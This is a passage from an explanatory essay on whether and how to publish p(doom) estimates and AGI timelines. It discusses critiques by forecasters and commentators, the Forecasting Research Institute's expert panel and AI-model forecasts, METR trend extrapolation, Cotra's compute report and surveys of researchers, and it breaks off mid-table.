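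The word "prevent" causes the most trouble. If a treaty would cut the risk of extinction from 40% to 4%, one person might think it prevents extinction while another, who won't accept more than 1%, thinks it doesn't, even though they agree about what the treaty would do. A defender of the question compared it to asking how to fix a door, where nobody would demand the probability that a new hinge will work. Someone else replied that predicting the future is much harder than fixing doors. For example, it would have been hard in 1875, or in 1920, to name the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next 50 years.

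One commenter suggested aiming for a risk from AI no higher than the background risk of nuclear war. This makes the target clearer, but you can't tell whether a policy meets it without estimating both risks. The policy question is a better way to start a conversation than p(doom), but people who pursue it far enough will still need probabilities.

### Vagueness, fatalism and double-counting

A 2026 LessWrong post by another writer who is deeply worried about AI calls p(doom) a "dumb meme" and makes three charges against it. The first is that the term is vague and people don't notice. The writer has met people who think AI might kill 99.999% of humanity but keep a few thousand people alive for science, and who therefore put their p(doom) at about zero. *Stop talking about p(doom)* made a similar complaint in 2024. The obvious reply is that speakers can define the event. One commenter on the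 2026 post does so by giving the chance that everyone dies within a generation of superintelligence arriving, and adds that other bad outcomes are also likely.

Another commenter pointed out that "I'm worried about AI risk" is no less vague than "my p(doom) is 50%". The writer agreed but thinks people recognize the first statement as vague, whereas they treat the second as a clear claim and talk past each other. That difference is real, but words can also hide how worried someone is. A third commenter described AI safety researchers who are cheerful and call the risk "high", as a climate scientist might, when they privately think that you and your children will most likely die. If you ask for their p(doom), they usually tell you, even if they first say how much they dislike the question.

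The second charge is that trading these numbers encourages fatalism. If someone asks for the probability that you will say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute, you can decide whether to say it. The writer thinks humanity is in a similar position with AI, and that a forecast can change what people decide. If you tell your wife there's an 8% chance you will divorce within five years, she may take it as a sign that you aren't committed and raise her own estimate to 14%, and then you raise yours. Company heads who predict that their rivals will never slow down may similarly be telling those rivals that they don't intend to either.

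A low number can do damage too. Suppose Nadia thinks the risk is 5% if the world slows AI development and 60% if it doesn't, and she is 90% sure it will slow down. Her p(doom) is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%, or 10.5%. If her listeners hear only the 10.5%, they may conclude that nobody needs to slow down. If that belief cut the chance of a slowdown to 50%, the risk by her own estimates would rise to 32.5%.

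Several commenters answered that one person's actions barely change the total risk. One guessed that the difference between his best and worst possible choices was less than 0.01 percentage points, so he could forecast the outcome much as he would forecast the weather. Another said that the captain of a high school football team playing against professionals should try everything to win and still expect to lose. These replies work for almost everyone, but not for a president or the head of a leading AI company, whose choices could change the risk a great deal and whose estimates are the ones that make the news. It makes more sense to ask such a person what the risk would be if they slowed down and what it would be if they didn't.

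The third charge is that trading estimates leads to double-counting. People adjust their estimates towards the ones they have heard, so anyone who then averages the estimates counts the same opinions more than once. The writer avoids this by keeping two separate estimates. The first, meant for averaging, is a p(doom) of 100%, because every time the writer tries to tell a concrete story in which superintelligence goes well, without assuming some mysterious breakthrough, the story fails. The second allows for ignorance and is a good deal lower. One commenter objected that allowing for ignorance needn't mean copying other people, since he does it by making his own comparisons with past cases, such as how often the first standing armies staged coups.

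The writer would rather people exchanged the evidence that changed their minds. A gloomy man might start out, for no good reason, with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime, then learn of a promising alignment technique and lower his odds to 9 to 1. If he reports only his p(doom) of 90%, he sounds like a pessimist. It would be more useful for him to describe the technique and say he thinks it cut the odds of extinction by a factor of 11, because you can apply that factor to your own starting odds if you agree with him about the technique. This is good advice for a long conversation, but it's harder to follow in a television interview and doesn't help a listener who can't judge the technique.

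### When a date becomes a deadline

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause development of the most advanced AI. On the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, she complained that she had seen people abandon projects that might not peak until 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse. She said they treated the median of their timeline as a deadline after which their work wouldn't count.

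The mistake is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose a project would finish in 2031 and do 100 units of good if AGI hasn't arrived by then, and none otherwise. A rushed alternative would finish at the end of 2027 and do 25 units on the same condition. If your median for AGI is 2029, you might still give a 40% chance that it arrives after 2031 and a 90% chance that it arrives after 2027. The slow project is then worth 40 units on average and the rushed one 22.5. The slow project is the better choice, even though you think AGI will probably arrive before it's finished.

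But if new evidence cut the 40% to 20%, the slow project would be worth only 20 units and switching would be better. So forecasts can matter, and several people who replied to Elmore gave examples. Someone who wants to influence the American government should concentrate on Republicans if the important decisions will come before January 2029, but has less reason to if they will come later. A student has to decide whether there is time for a doctorate. Elmore agreed that planning a career is one of the better reasons to think about timelines, though she had met people who assumed a doctorate was out of the question, as if they could do nothing useful until they finished it.

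She said her example of abandoned projects came from PauseAI, where some people thought protests would take too long and wanted to go viral on social media instead. So it rests on a few cases from an organisation whose strategy was in dispute. Her argument also works best for a campaign like hers, which she thinks is worth running however soon AGI comes. And the people she describes would have done better to consider the full range of their forecasts, including the years after the median, so her example is a stronger reason to stop quoting single dates than to stop forecasting.

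### The forecasts that refusers still make

Even people who refuse to give a number find it hard to avoid forecasting. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a character presses Yudkowsky, who admits that his behaviour seems to reveal a median date for AGI "well before 2050". Yudkowsky also accepts that anyone who plans and acts is giving some futures more weight than others, whether or not they like to acknowledge it.

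In a later forum discussion about the Open Philanthropy report, Yudkowsky wrote that it is better to admit ignorance than to say "a bunch of wrong stuff". A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had done more than admit ignorance, because he had bet the economist Bryan Caplan that the world would end by 2030, tweeted about children not living to see kindergarten, and attacked forecasts of 2050 far more often than very early ones. The commenter inferred a median forecast of 2028 to 2030 and argued that if AI capable of destroying humanity came after 2037, Yudkowsky's implied forecast would have done worse than the report's explicit one.

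The bet is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Caplan (2017), he paid Yudkowsky $100 that January, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. Without interest, Yudkowsky would expect to gain only if he thought the chance of doom was above 50%, and Alexander read the bet as even odds, "albeit not totally seriously". But Yudkowsky can invest the money for 13 years. At 2% a year above inflation, his $100 would grow to about $129, and he would expect to gain if he thought the chance of doom was above about 35%. At 5.5%, the $100 would double, and the bet would be worth taking even if he thought doom was impossible. Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

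Yudkowsky also explained in a comment under Caplan's post that he wasn't after the money. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one that AlphaGo wouldn't beat Lee Sedol at Go and one that Donald Trump wouldn't win the presidency, while Caplan had won all of his bets. So Yudkowsky jokingly tried to use Caplan's luck to save the world. He said the bet didn't necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", but that people might draw conclusions from the fact that survival until 2030 seemed like the most he could reasonably ask of Caplan's luck.

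The kindergarten remark is no easier to interpret. The commenter, who paraphrased it rather than quoting it, took it to imply a date of about 2028. That inference depends heavily on whether Yudkowsky meant that young children would die or that they might. Another of his tweets points to a later date. He asked when the last person who would ever become employable at intellectual work had been born, and suggested 2016 or 2020. People born in those years will start work between about 2034 and 2042. A different forum user put Yudkowsky's median at around 2040, or 2045 at the latest, based on what he wrote in 2021.

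Because Yudkowsky refused to give a date, his readers have attributed to him medians more than a decade apart, and it is harder for them to find out whether he was right. Not everyone owes the public a number. Nanda can decline to give one without misleading anybody, as long as he isn't telling others that their estimates are too low. But Yudkowsky told the Open Philanthropy forecasters that their timelines were too long, so it's reasonable to ask him roughly how much too long. He could have given a range of 20 years and said he didn't trust it.

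### When the head of an AI company declines

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also declines to give a number, but his position is very different from Nanda's. In July 2026, he was in Washington to talk to lawmakers and officials about AI policy and OpenAI's upcoming models when a reporter asked him for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. According to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), he said the odds were "very low" but wouldn't give a figure or a range. He said anyone who would must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future.

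Altman made a forecast when he called the risk "very low", and it's one that favours his company. The phrase is vague enough to cover both one in a million and 3%, though a lawmaker might ignore the first and would surely want to act on the second. He needs some way of estimating the risk to call it very low, and if he has one, he could have given a range.

Altman was asked again in September, after two Anthropic researchers had warned publicly about extinction. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026), a Reuters report, says he didn't know how anyone could arrive at an estimate of 10%, but thought a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade would be unacceptable. In the same interview, with Fortune's editor, Shontell (2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*), he said that OpenAI wouldn't sell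 shares to the public until 2027 because of the safety concerns. In October he called the chance of AI ending civilisation "non-zero", according to 赵 (Zhao) in *Altman深度访谈*, a Chinese summary of an interview with Vanity Fair. He was less guarded years earlier, when he said that AI would "probably" lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, a remark Afifi-Sabet (2026) returned to in *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*.

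None of this shows Altman is hiding a number. He may be as unsure as Nanda, and his decision to delay the share sale suggests he takes the danger seriously. Company heads who do give numbers have interests too. Some critics think talk of extinction is marketing, or a way to keep new competitors out, and Altman told Vanity Fair that some people do use the risk as an excuse to concentrate power. But Nanda is withholding only one researcher's opinion, while Altman helps decide how much risk everyone else runs, so the public has a stronger claim to know how Altman thinks about it. He has said 10% would be too much. A reporter could ask him whether 1% would be, and he could answer without predicting anything.

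## The case for publishing, and for publishing with conditions

Phrases like Altman's "very low" caused misunderstandings in government long before people applied them to AI. In March 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office, later recalled that a senior State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the people who had agreed on the wording with him. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

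Kent wanted to give such phrases fixed meanings. "Probable", for example, would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought numbers implied more exactness than the subject allowed, and many critics say the same about p(doom). But the vague phrase hadn't made Kent's office more careful, since people had signed the same sentence without finding out that they disagreed.

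They at least agreed on the event, which was an attack on one country in one year. When someone gives a p(doom) without defining it, the listener often has to guess what event it refers to, so replacing "very low" with a percentage solves only part of the problem.

Numbers also make it easier to hold forecasters to account. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI and careers, argued that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and gave figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. Many readers accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked his figures and found that they had been too low. Superforecasters had underestimated progress by more than he had. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to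 take six to eighteen. Nobody could have made this comparison if the forecasters had said only that AI would improve quickly. This supports publishing dates and capability forecasts more than it supports publishing a p(doom), which nobody can score in the same way.

### Finding out where people disagree

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, regularly asks his guests for their p(doom). He says more than a third of them don't accept a range of 10% to 90%. He accepts that if everyone's answer fell within that range, arguing about whether 30% or 70% was better would be a waste of time. He thinks the question may yield only about one bit of information, roughly the answer to a yes-or-no question, but that it's the most important bit to have at the start of a conversation.

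Shapira's best example is a debate between Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against building superintelligence, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has worked in the White House. Shapira found the debate much clearer once Tegmark had put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball had put his below 0.1%. Tegmark's odds of doom are at least 9 to 1 in favour and Ball's are at least 999 to 1 against, so their odds differ by a factor of at least about 9,000. Shapira thinks their policy differences mostly follow from this gap.

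The difference between Tegmark's and Ball's risk estimates may explain why they disagree about policy, but their policy views may also have influenced their estimates. Someone who distrusts regulation has a motive to find the risk small, and someone who has spent years campaigning against a technology has a motive to find it large. Both explanations are consistent with the two numbers, so we can't tell from them why Tegmark and Ball disagree.

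Numerical estimates show how far apart people are, which makes it easier to ask why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. A compromise like "AI poses some risk" would have hidden this gap of more than 160-fold. A participant in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found it frustrating to argue about a well-defined p(doom), but he learned from the argument that the main disagreement was about whether AI would transform the world this century.

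There is also a moral argument for publishing. An engineer who thinks a bridge has a one-in-five chance of collapsing this winter ought to tell the people who drive over it, even if she can't prove the estimate. Scientists usually keep quiet until their evidence is strong. Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote a book on existential risk, thinks this is the wrong norm for AI, because policymakers need whatever partial evidence exists now.

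The engineer can fulfill her duty to warn people without giving a percentage, but drivers choosing between the bridge and a two-hour detour need some idea of the odds. Warnings also compete for attention. Harford complains that talk of AI doom distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and financial crises, and he says the most dangerous risks are those we have stopped watching. So anyone who publishes a frightening number they barely believe may draw attention away from a danger supported by better evidence.

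### Using a probability in a cost-benefit calculation

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) asks how much existential risk a benevolent planner acting for all of humanity would accept in exchange for the faster economic growth that AI might bring, and how much the planner would pay to reduce that risk. It finds that even a low risk of catastrophe justifies large spending on safety, and it calls the present level an "alarming underinvestment".

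A much simpler calculation than theirs shows how the value of a safety programme depends on p(doom). Suppose people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, which values a life at $10 million. Suppose also that the programme would remove a tenth of the extinction risk p, whatever p is. The programme is then worth p × 0.1 × $10 million to each person.

| p(doom) | Risk removed | Value of the programme per person |
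|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 percentage points | $1,000 |
| 1% | 0.1 percentage points | $10,000 |
| 10% | 1 percentage point | $100,000 |

The answer is a hundred times larger at 10% than at 0.1%, but the decision may be the same. A programme that costs $500 per person, or about $170 billion for the United States, is worth funding in every row. A programme that costs $20,000 per person is worth funding only if p(doom) is above 2%, so people deciding whether to fund it have reason to argue about both p(doom) and the assumed tenth, which is just as hard to estimate.

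The decision whether to build the technology at all also depends on how much better it could make life. Suppose a year of life is worth 1 unit today and would be worth u units in an extremely rich AI economy, and that extinction is worth 0. If p is p(doom), building the AI has an expected value of (1 − p) × u, so the planner should build it only if p is below 1 − 1/u. If unlimited wealth could make life at most 5% better, u is 1.05 and the limit is about 4.8%. The planner would then build the AI at a p(doom) of 0.1% and refuse at 10%. If wealth could make life ten times better, the limit would be 90% and the planner would build it at either p(doom).

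Growiec and Prettner's result depends on the same point. With what they consider realistic risk aversion, their planner may prefer not to develop the technology if nobody can eliminate the extinction risk. They can reverse this result only by assuming that extra consumption improves life without limit. Two economists who agree on a p(doom) of 10% could therefore disagree about whether to go ahead, because only one of them thinks a life of endless abundance would be far better than a comfortable life today.

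The p(doom) used in such a calculation also has to cover the same events as the calculation itself. Growiec and Prettner count only AI takeovers, not accidents or deliberate misuse, so a p(doom) that includes terrorists using AI-designed viruses would not fit their calculation.

### Ranges and broad timelines

Many people would publish only under conditions that meet the critics' objections. The simplest condition is to give a range. Ord has argued in detail that most people should have "broad" AGI timelines, spread over decades, rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people from different fields disagree about the date, so to hold a narrow range you would have to be confident that you see more clearly than nearly all of them. Ord also points out that forecasters who are famous for one date usually have a broad distribution.

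Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, is known for short timelines and for co-writing *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. In 2026, Ord reproduced Kokotajlo's distribution at that time for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also split Kokotajlo's probability for transformative AI across American presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. By Kokotajlo's own estimate, a campaigner who planned only for the likeliest term would have had a 65% chance of planning for the wrong period.

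Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years away. He thinks an intelligent policymaker who understood a distribution like Kokotajlo's would sum it up as "you have no idea when it will happen". That summary would understate how informative the distribution is, but Ord prefers it to "four years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five years.

Readers pointed out that most people don't think in distributions. One asked what to tell friends who want to know when the AI apocalypse is coming. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule it out before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Someone else proposed giving three numbers, the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, much as American universities report admitted students' test scores. The first reader thought three numbers would confuse more than 90% of the people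 he knows.

A single year also gets more attention than a range. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when work on *AI 2027* began, but it had moved to 2028 by publication, and one co-author's median was 2031. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had been open about their uncertainty, yet many news outlets reported the year in the title as a firm prediction. Ord worries that people will dismiss them if 2027 passes uneventfully.

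A range as wide as Ord's is also hard to prove wrong. AI would have to arrive within three years or take more than a century to fall outside it, and he already gives those outcomes a combined 20%. A minister who hears such a range may feel free to pick whichever date suits her. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't erupt because experts find that outcome credible too.

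A broad timeline also doesn't settle what to work on. One reader, who gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, agreed with Ord about uncertainty but thought most people should concentrate on the early scenarios. The reader argued that fewer people are working on them now and that the danger is greater if AI comes soon. Ord accepts that some hedging towards early dates makes sense, but he suspects that people already working on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early dates.

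### Saying whose number it is

A range doesn't show how many people's thinking went into it. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, suspected that people were treating each other's AGI dates as independent evidence when the dates all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". If nine colleagues tell you 2035 and eight of them got it from the ninth, you have heard only one independent estimate. Clarke feared that people would become too confident as a result, and that groups of friends would converge on a date for no good reason.

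Clarke proposes that people who haven't had time to form their own view should say whom they are deferring to and how, and that anyone who asks for a date should also ask how the other person arrived at it. One of Clarke's sample answers is "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines", because she seems to have thought about it most. (Ajeya Cotra wrote the Open Philanthropy report that Yudkowsky attacked.) In another, the speaker put their own numbers into Cotra's framework after 30 minutes' thought and got a median of 2030, but doesn't know whether they accept all its assumptions. A third speaker has no independent view and says "I honestly don't know who to defer to".

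People who do have a view of their own can give two numbers. One is their independent impression, which is what they would believe from the arguments and evidence alone. The other is their all-things-considered view, which also gives weight to what other people believe. Suppose Priya's own reading of the evidence gives a p(doom) of 5%, but several people she respects say 30%, so she settles on 15%. The 15% is the number to use for predicting how she would bet, but anyone averaging opinions should use her 5%, because they will probably count those other people separately. The reader who disagreed with Ord about early scenarios usually gives probabilities close to his independent impression, to avoid a cascade in which everyone follows everyone else. He said that deferring to others makes his distribution a little wider and its median a little later.

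Adopting an argument because it convinces you isn't deference, at least as the forum uses the word, but it's often hard to tell the two apart. A commenter on Clarke's post described hearing someone say that AI is a certain number of years away for certain technical reasons. You may think you are weighing the reasons when you are trusting the speaker, who has also chosen which reasons you hear.

Another commenter remembered hearing from more than a dozen people in 2018 that AI would soon reach some milestone. Almost none of them could explain why; they had heard it from smart people they trusted. The commenter asked a couple of those trusted people and traced the prediction to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. It came true about a year later. Deferring to Hassabis worked, but anyone who counted a dozen independent opinions greatly overestimated the evidence.

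Clarke's rule would add only a sentence or two to a conversation, but most headlines don't have room for that. It also depends on people being willing to answer. The same commenter had spent a year asking people whom they deferred to, and mostly got no reply. If everyone did answer and the same few names kept coming up, those people might become even more influential, though listeners would know they were hearing the same few opinions. Clarke also launched a survey to find out who those few people are.

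### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute meets several of these conditions with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Over three years, the institute is regularly collecting forecasts from AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Ezra Karger, an economist at the institute, had earlier argued in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* for tracking such forecasts over time. He pointed out that economists have regularly surveyed forecasters about inflation and unemployment since the 1960s, and thought discussions of existential risk would benefit from similar records.

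Surveying the same people again shows whether they have changed their minds. In 2025 and again nine months later, panelists rated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Among the experts who answered both times, the share who thought the most likely outcome was a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53% by spring 2026. You couldn't detect a shift like this from a list of celebrities' p(doom)s, because different people give them at different times about different events.

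The panel also asks experts for full ranges. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in the forecasts came from experts' own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. If only each expert's best guess had been published, readers would have seen the disagreement but not the experts' own uncertainty.

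The panel's forecasts of catastrophe specify an event and a deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant by 2030. The estimate rose to 5% if progress is rapid and AI can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

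The same experts gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Someone who asked these experts only for a p(doom) would have missed that they expect serious harm from AI and that most of them don't expect it to kill a tenth of humanity.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about benefits in its next survey. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, a difference of 1.15 million. If a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of eight billion people, raising its risk from 1% to 5% adds at least 32 million expected deaths. It would take about 28 years of saving 1.15 million lives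 a year to offset that. This doesn't show that slow progress is better, because it leaves out most of the benefits, including the ten years that the experts expect rapid progress to add to American life expectancy by 2100. But anyone who disagrees with the result can say which number they would change.

Precise questions also have drawbacks. If AI systems took permanent control of the world but killed few people, that would not count as a catastrophe under the panel's question. The experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

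A forecast's condition is also easily lost in a headline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) says under one heading that the experts' median forecast is for AGI by 2050. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 was their median date if that happens. Someone with those views would give AGI by 2050 a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and her overall median would be in the late 2050s. The main text defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote sets a higher bar, describing a system that beats the best humans on the vast majority of such tasks.

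The Forecasting Research Institute has corrected a similar problem before. An update to its *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute revised its first report after a critic noticed that it had misdescribed a question in which people were predicting the panel's own later judgement. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment (2026) complained that the summary of another survey made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than the full report did. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells human forecasts, but readers can easily check its complaint against the full report.

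Forecasters can answer Yudkowsky's objection that the risk depends on what people do by giving separate probabilities for different policies or speeds of progress, but these probabilities can also mislead readers. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out hard or easy to control. If it is hard to control, the risk of catastrophe is 40% without a halt in development and 20% with one, and governments notice the danger and halt development 80% of the time. If it is easy to control, the risk is 4% without a halt and 2% with one, and governments halt development only 10% of the time. A halt cuts the risk in half either way. Yet a forecaster who knew all these probabilities would give catastrophe an 18% chance if governments halt and only about 10.5% if they don't, because most halts happen when AI is hard to control. A newspaper could accurately report both numbers and leave its readers believing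 that halts make catastrophe more likely. To avoid this, people collecting forecasts have to ask how likely catastrophe would be if someone imposed the policy regardless of how dangerous AI turned out to be.

A panel also takes weeks to answer. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, experts predicted the longest software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR, a group that tests AI models, reported that one model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

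### Forecasts from AI models

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a faster alternative, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard in which AI models make the forecasts. Each week, each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the first published forecasts came from GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, and that the headline figure is the median of the four.

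The table compares their forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity with the expert panel's answers to a similar question.

| By | Experts, slow AI progress | Experts, rapid AI progress | Experts, overall | AI models, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 12.3% |

The models also forecast much smaller disasters, such as cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics and harm from misaligned AI. Harford saw more promise in this project than in p(doom), partly because people may learn something about larger losses from smaller ones. Suppose the models gave 10% to each of 100 unrelated small disasters and 30 of them happened. Nobody should then trust the 0.47% without a good explanation. If about ten happened, that would be encouraging, but it would be weaker evidence about extinction.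 A hundred small cyberattacks may show how often larger ones will happen, as with asteroid impacts, but still reveal little about whether an AI system would try to take over.

One threshold for these smaller losses is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage, with illness counted as well, so a purely financial disaster could reach it. Combining these harms makes them easier to compare, but a reader who sees only "100,000 deaths" will misunderstand the forecast.

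AI models have earned some trust as forecasters. One reached parity with superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. But those questions could be resolved within months. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to find out how the models' success declines on other kinds of question, including conditional ones.

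AIRO already includes conditional questions. Each model forecasts how capable the best AI will be in six months, then estimates how the risk would change if progress exceeded that forecast. Given an outcome at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, the models' probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would turn 0.47% into about 0.67%. This shows how the models' risk estimates depend on AI progress, but nobody yet knows how accurate the models are on questions like this.

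The decimals also make the forecasts look more exact than they are. The single figure of 6% for 2050 comes from models whose individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Harford, writing soon after the launch, gave the figure as under 5%, perhaps because he saw a later run. The models may not be very independent either. They have probably learned from much of the same text, and when they search the web they can find the expert panel's forecasts, or Amodei's 25%, and move towards them. A reader who averaged AIRO with the panel would count some of the same opinions twice.

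Even people who define their own questions this carefully can misreport someone else's estimate. The institute's post introducing AIRO says Amodei has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, but he specified neither extinction nor a deadline.

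## Whether anyone can predict when AGI will arrive

People can eventually check a predicted date for AGI, which they mostly can't do with a p(doom), but the date may still have been a guess. Finding out whether such dates are informative requires looking at how forecasters arrive at them and how well the same forecasters have done on questions that already have answers.

### Continuing a trend

The simplest method is to measure something that has grown steadily, decide what level would amount to AGI, and work out when the trend will reach it. Forecasters have long done this with computing power. Many now use METR's measure of the longest software task that AI can complete with 80% success, where length is the time the task takes a person. In May 2026, that length was about three hours.

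METR previously estimated that task lengths doubled every seven months, which multiplies them by about 3.3 each year. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, put the newer rate at about tenfold a year. The table starts from a task length of three hours in May 2026 and projects both rates forward to three levels that someone might take for AGI.

| Task length needed | At 3.3 times a year | At 10 times a year |
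|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | Late 2029 | Early 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | Late 2031 | Early 2029 |
| A forty-year career (80,000 hours) | Late 2034 | Late 2030 |

The AI requirements in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 480, but at the faster growth rate their dates are less than three years apart. Choosing the wrong growth rate causes an error of about the same size. In the middle row, a threefold difference in yearly growth moves the date by nearly three years.

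So the forecaster has to know whether the recent rate will last. The forum post predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been making quick gains by using more of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and those gains would shrink once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the total. Even so, the post said the current rate suggested a median of about three years to AGI.

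The method also assumes that an AI system that can finish year-long software tasks can do everything else. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's finding that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Timing ten programmers on a two-month task costs far more than timing them on a one-hour task. This is a problem for anyone extending the trend line, because its latest points matter most.

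### Estimating what AGI would need

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which Yudkowsky attacked, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with the methods of 2020. She used biology to get a range of answers, from about 10²⁴ operations, the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood, to about 10⁴¹, the computation all nervous systems did over the whole of evolution. Most of her other estimates combined the brain's size with what researchers knew about training neural networks. She gave each estimate a weight, forecast how quickly chips and algorithms would improve and how much companies would spend, and worked out when somebody could afford the training run. Her median for that date was about 2050.

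A simplified example shows how such a model can go wrong. Suppose AGI needs 10³⁶ operations, and the largest training run in 2020 was worth 10²⁴, which leaves a gap of twelve factors of ten. If improvements in chips, algorithms and budgets together add one factor of ten every two years, AGI arrives in 2044, but if they add one every year, it arrives in 2032. The date could therefore be wrong by twelve years even if the biological estimate of the operations needed is exactly right.

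In a discussion on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, one complaint about Cotra's report was that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project". A commenter there thought people would do better to work out what AGI will look like than when it will come. The commenter argued that people living before the industrial revolution would have gained more from predicting which industries it would change than from predicting its date. That's probably true of someone choosing what to study, but it is less true of a government deciding whether a safety law can wait until after the next election.

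Cotra's model did make its assumptions explicit. A reader who thought she had underestimated how fast algorithms improve could change that number and get a new date, which isn't possible when a forecaster gives only a date.

### Asking AI researchers

Researchers have been answering surveys about AGI for more than a decade. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) began a series of surveys with similar questions. The first went to 1,634 researchers with papers at two leading conferences, and 352 replied.

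The 2023 round was much larger. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) got answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues, about 15% of those they contacted. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible and ignore how long employers would take to adopt it.

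| Survey round | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
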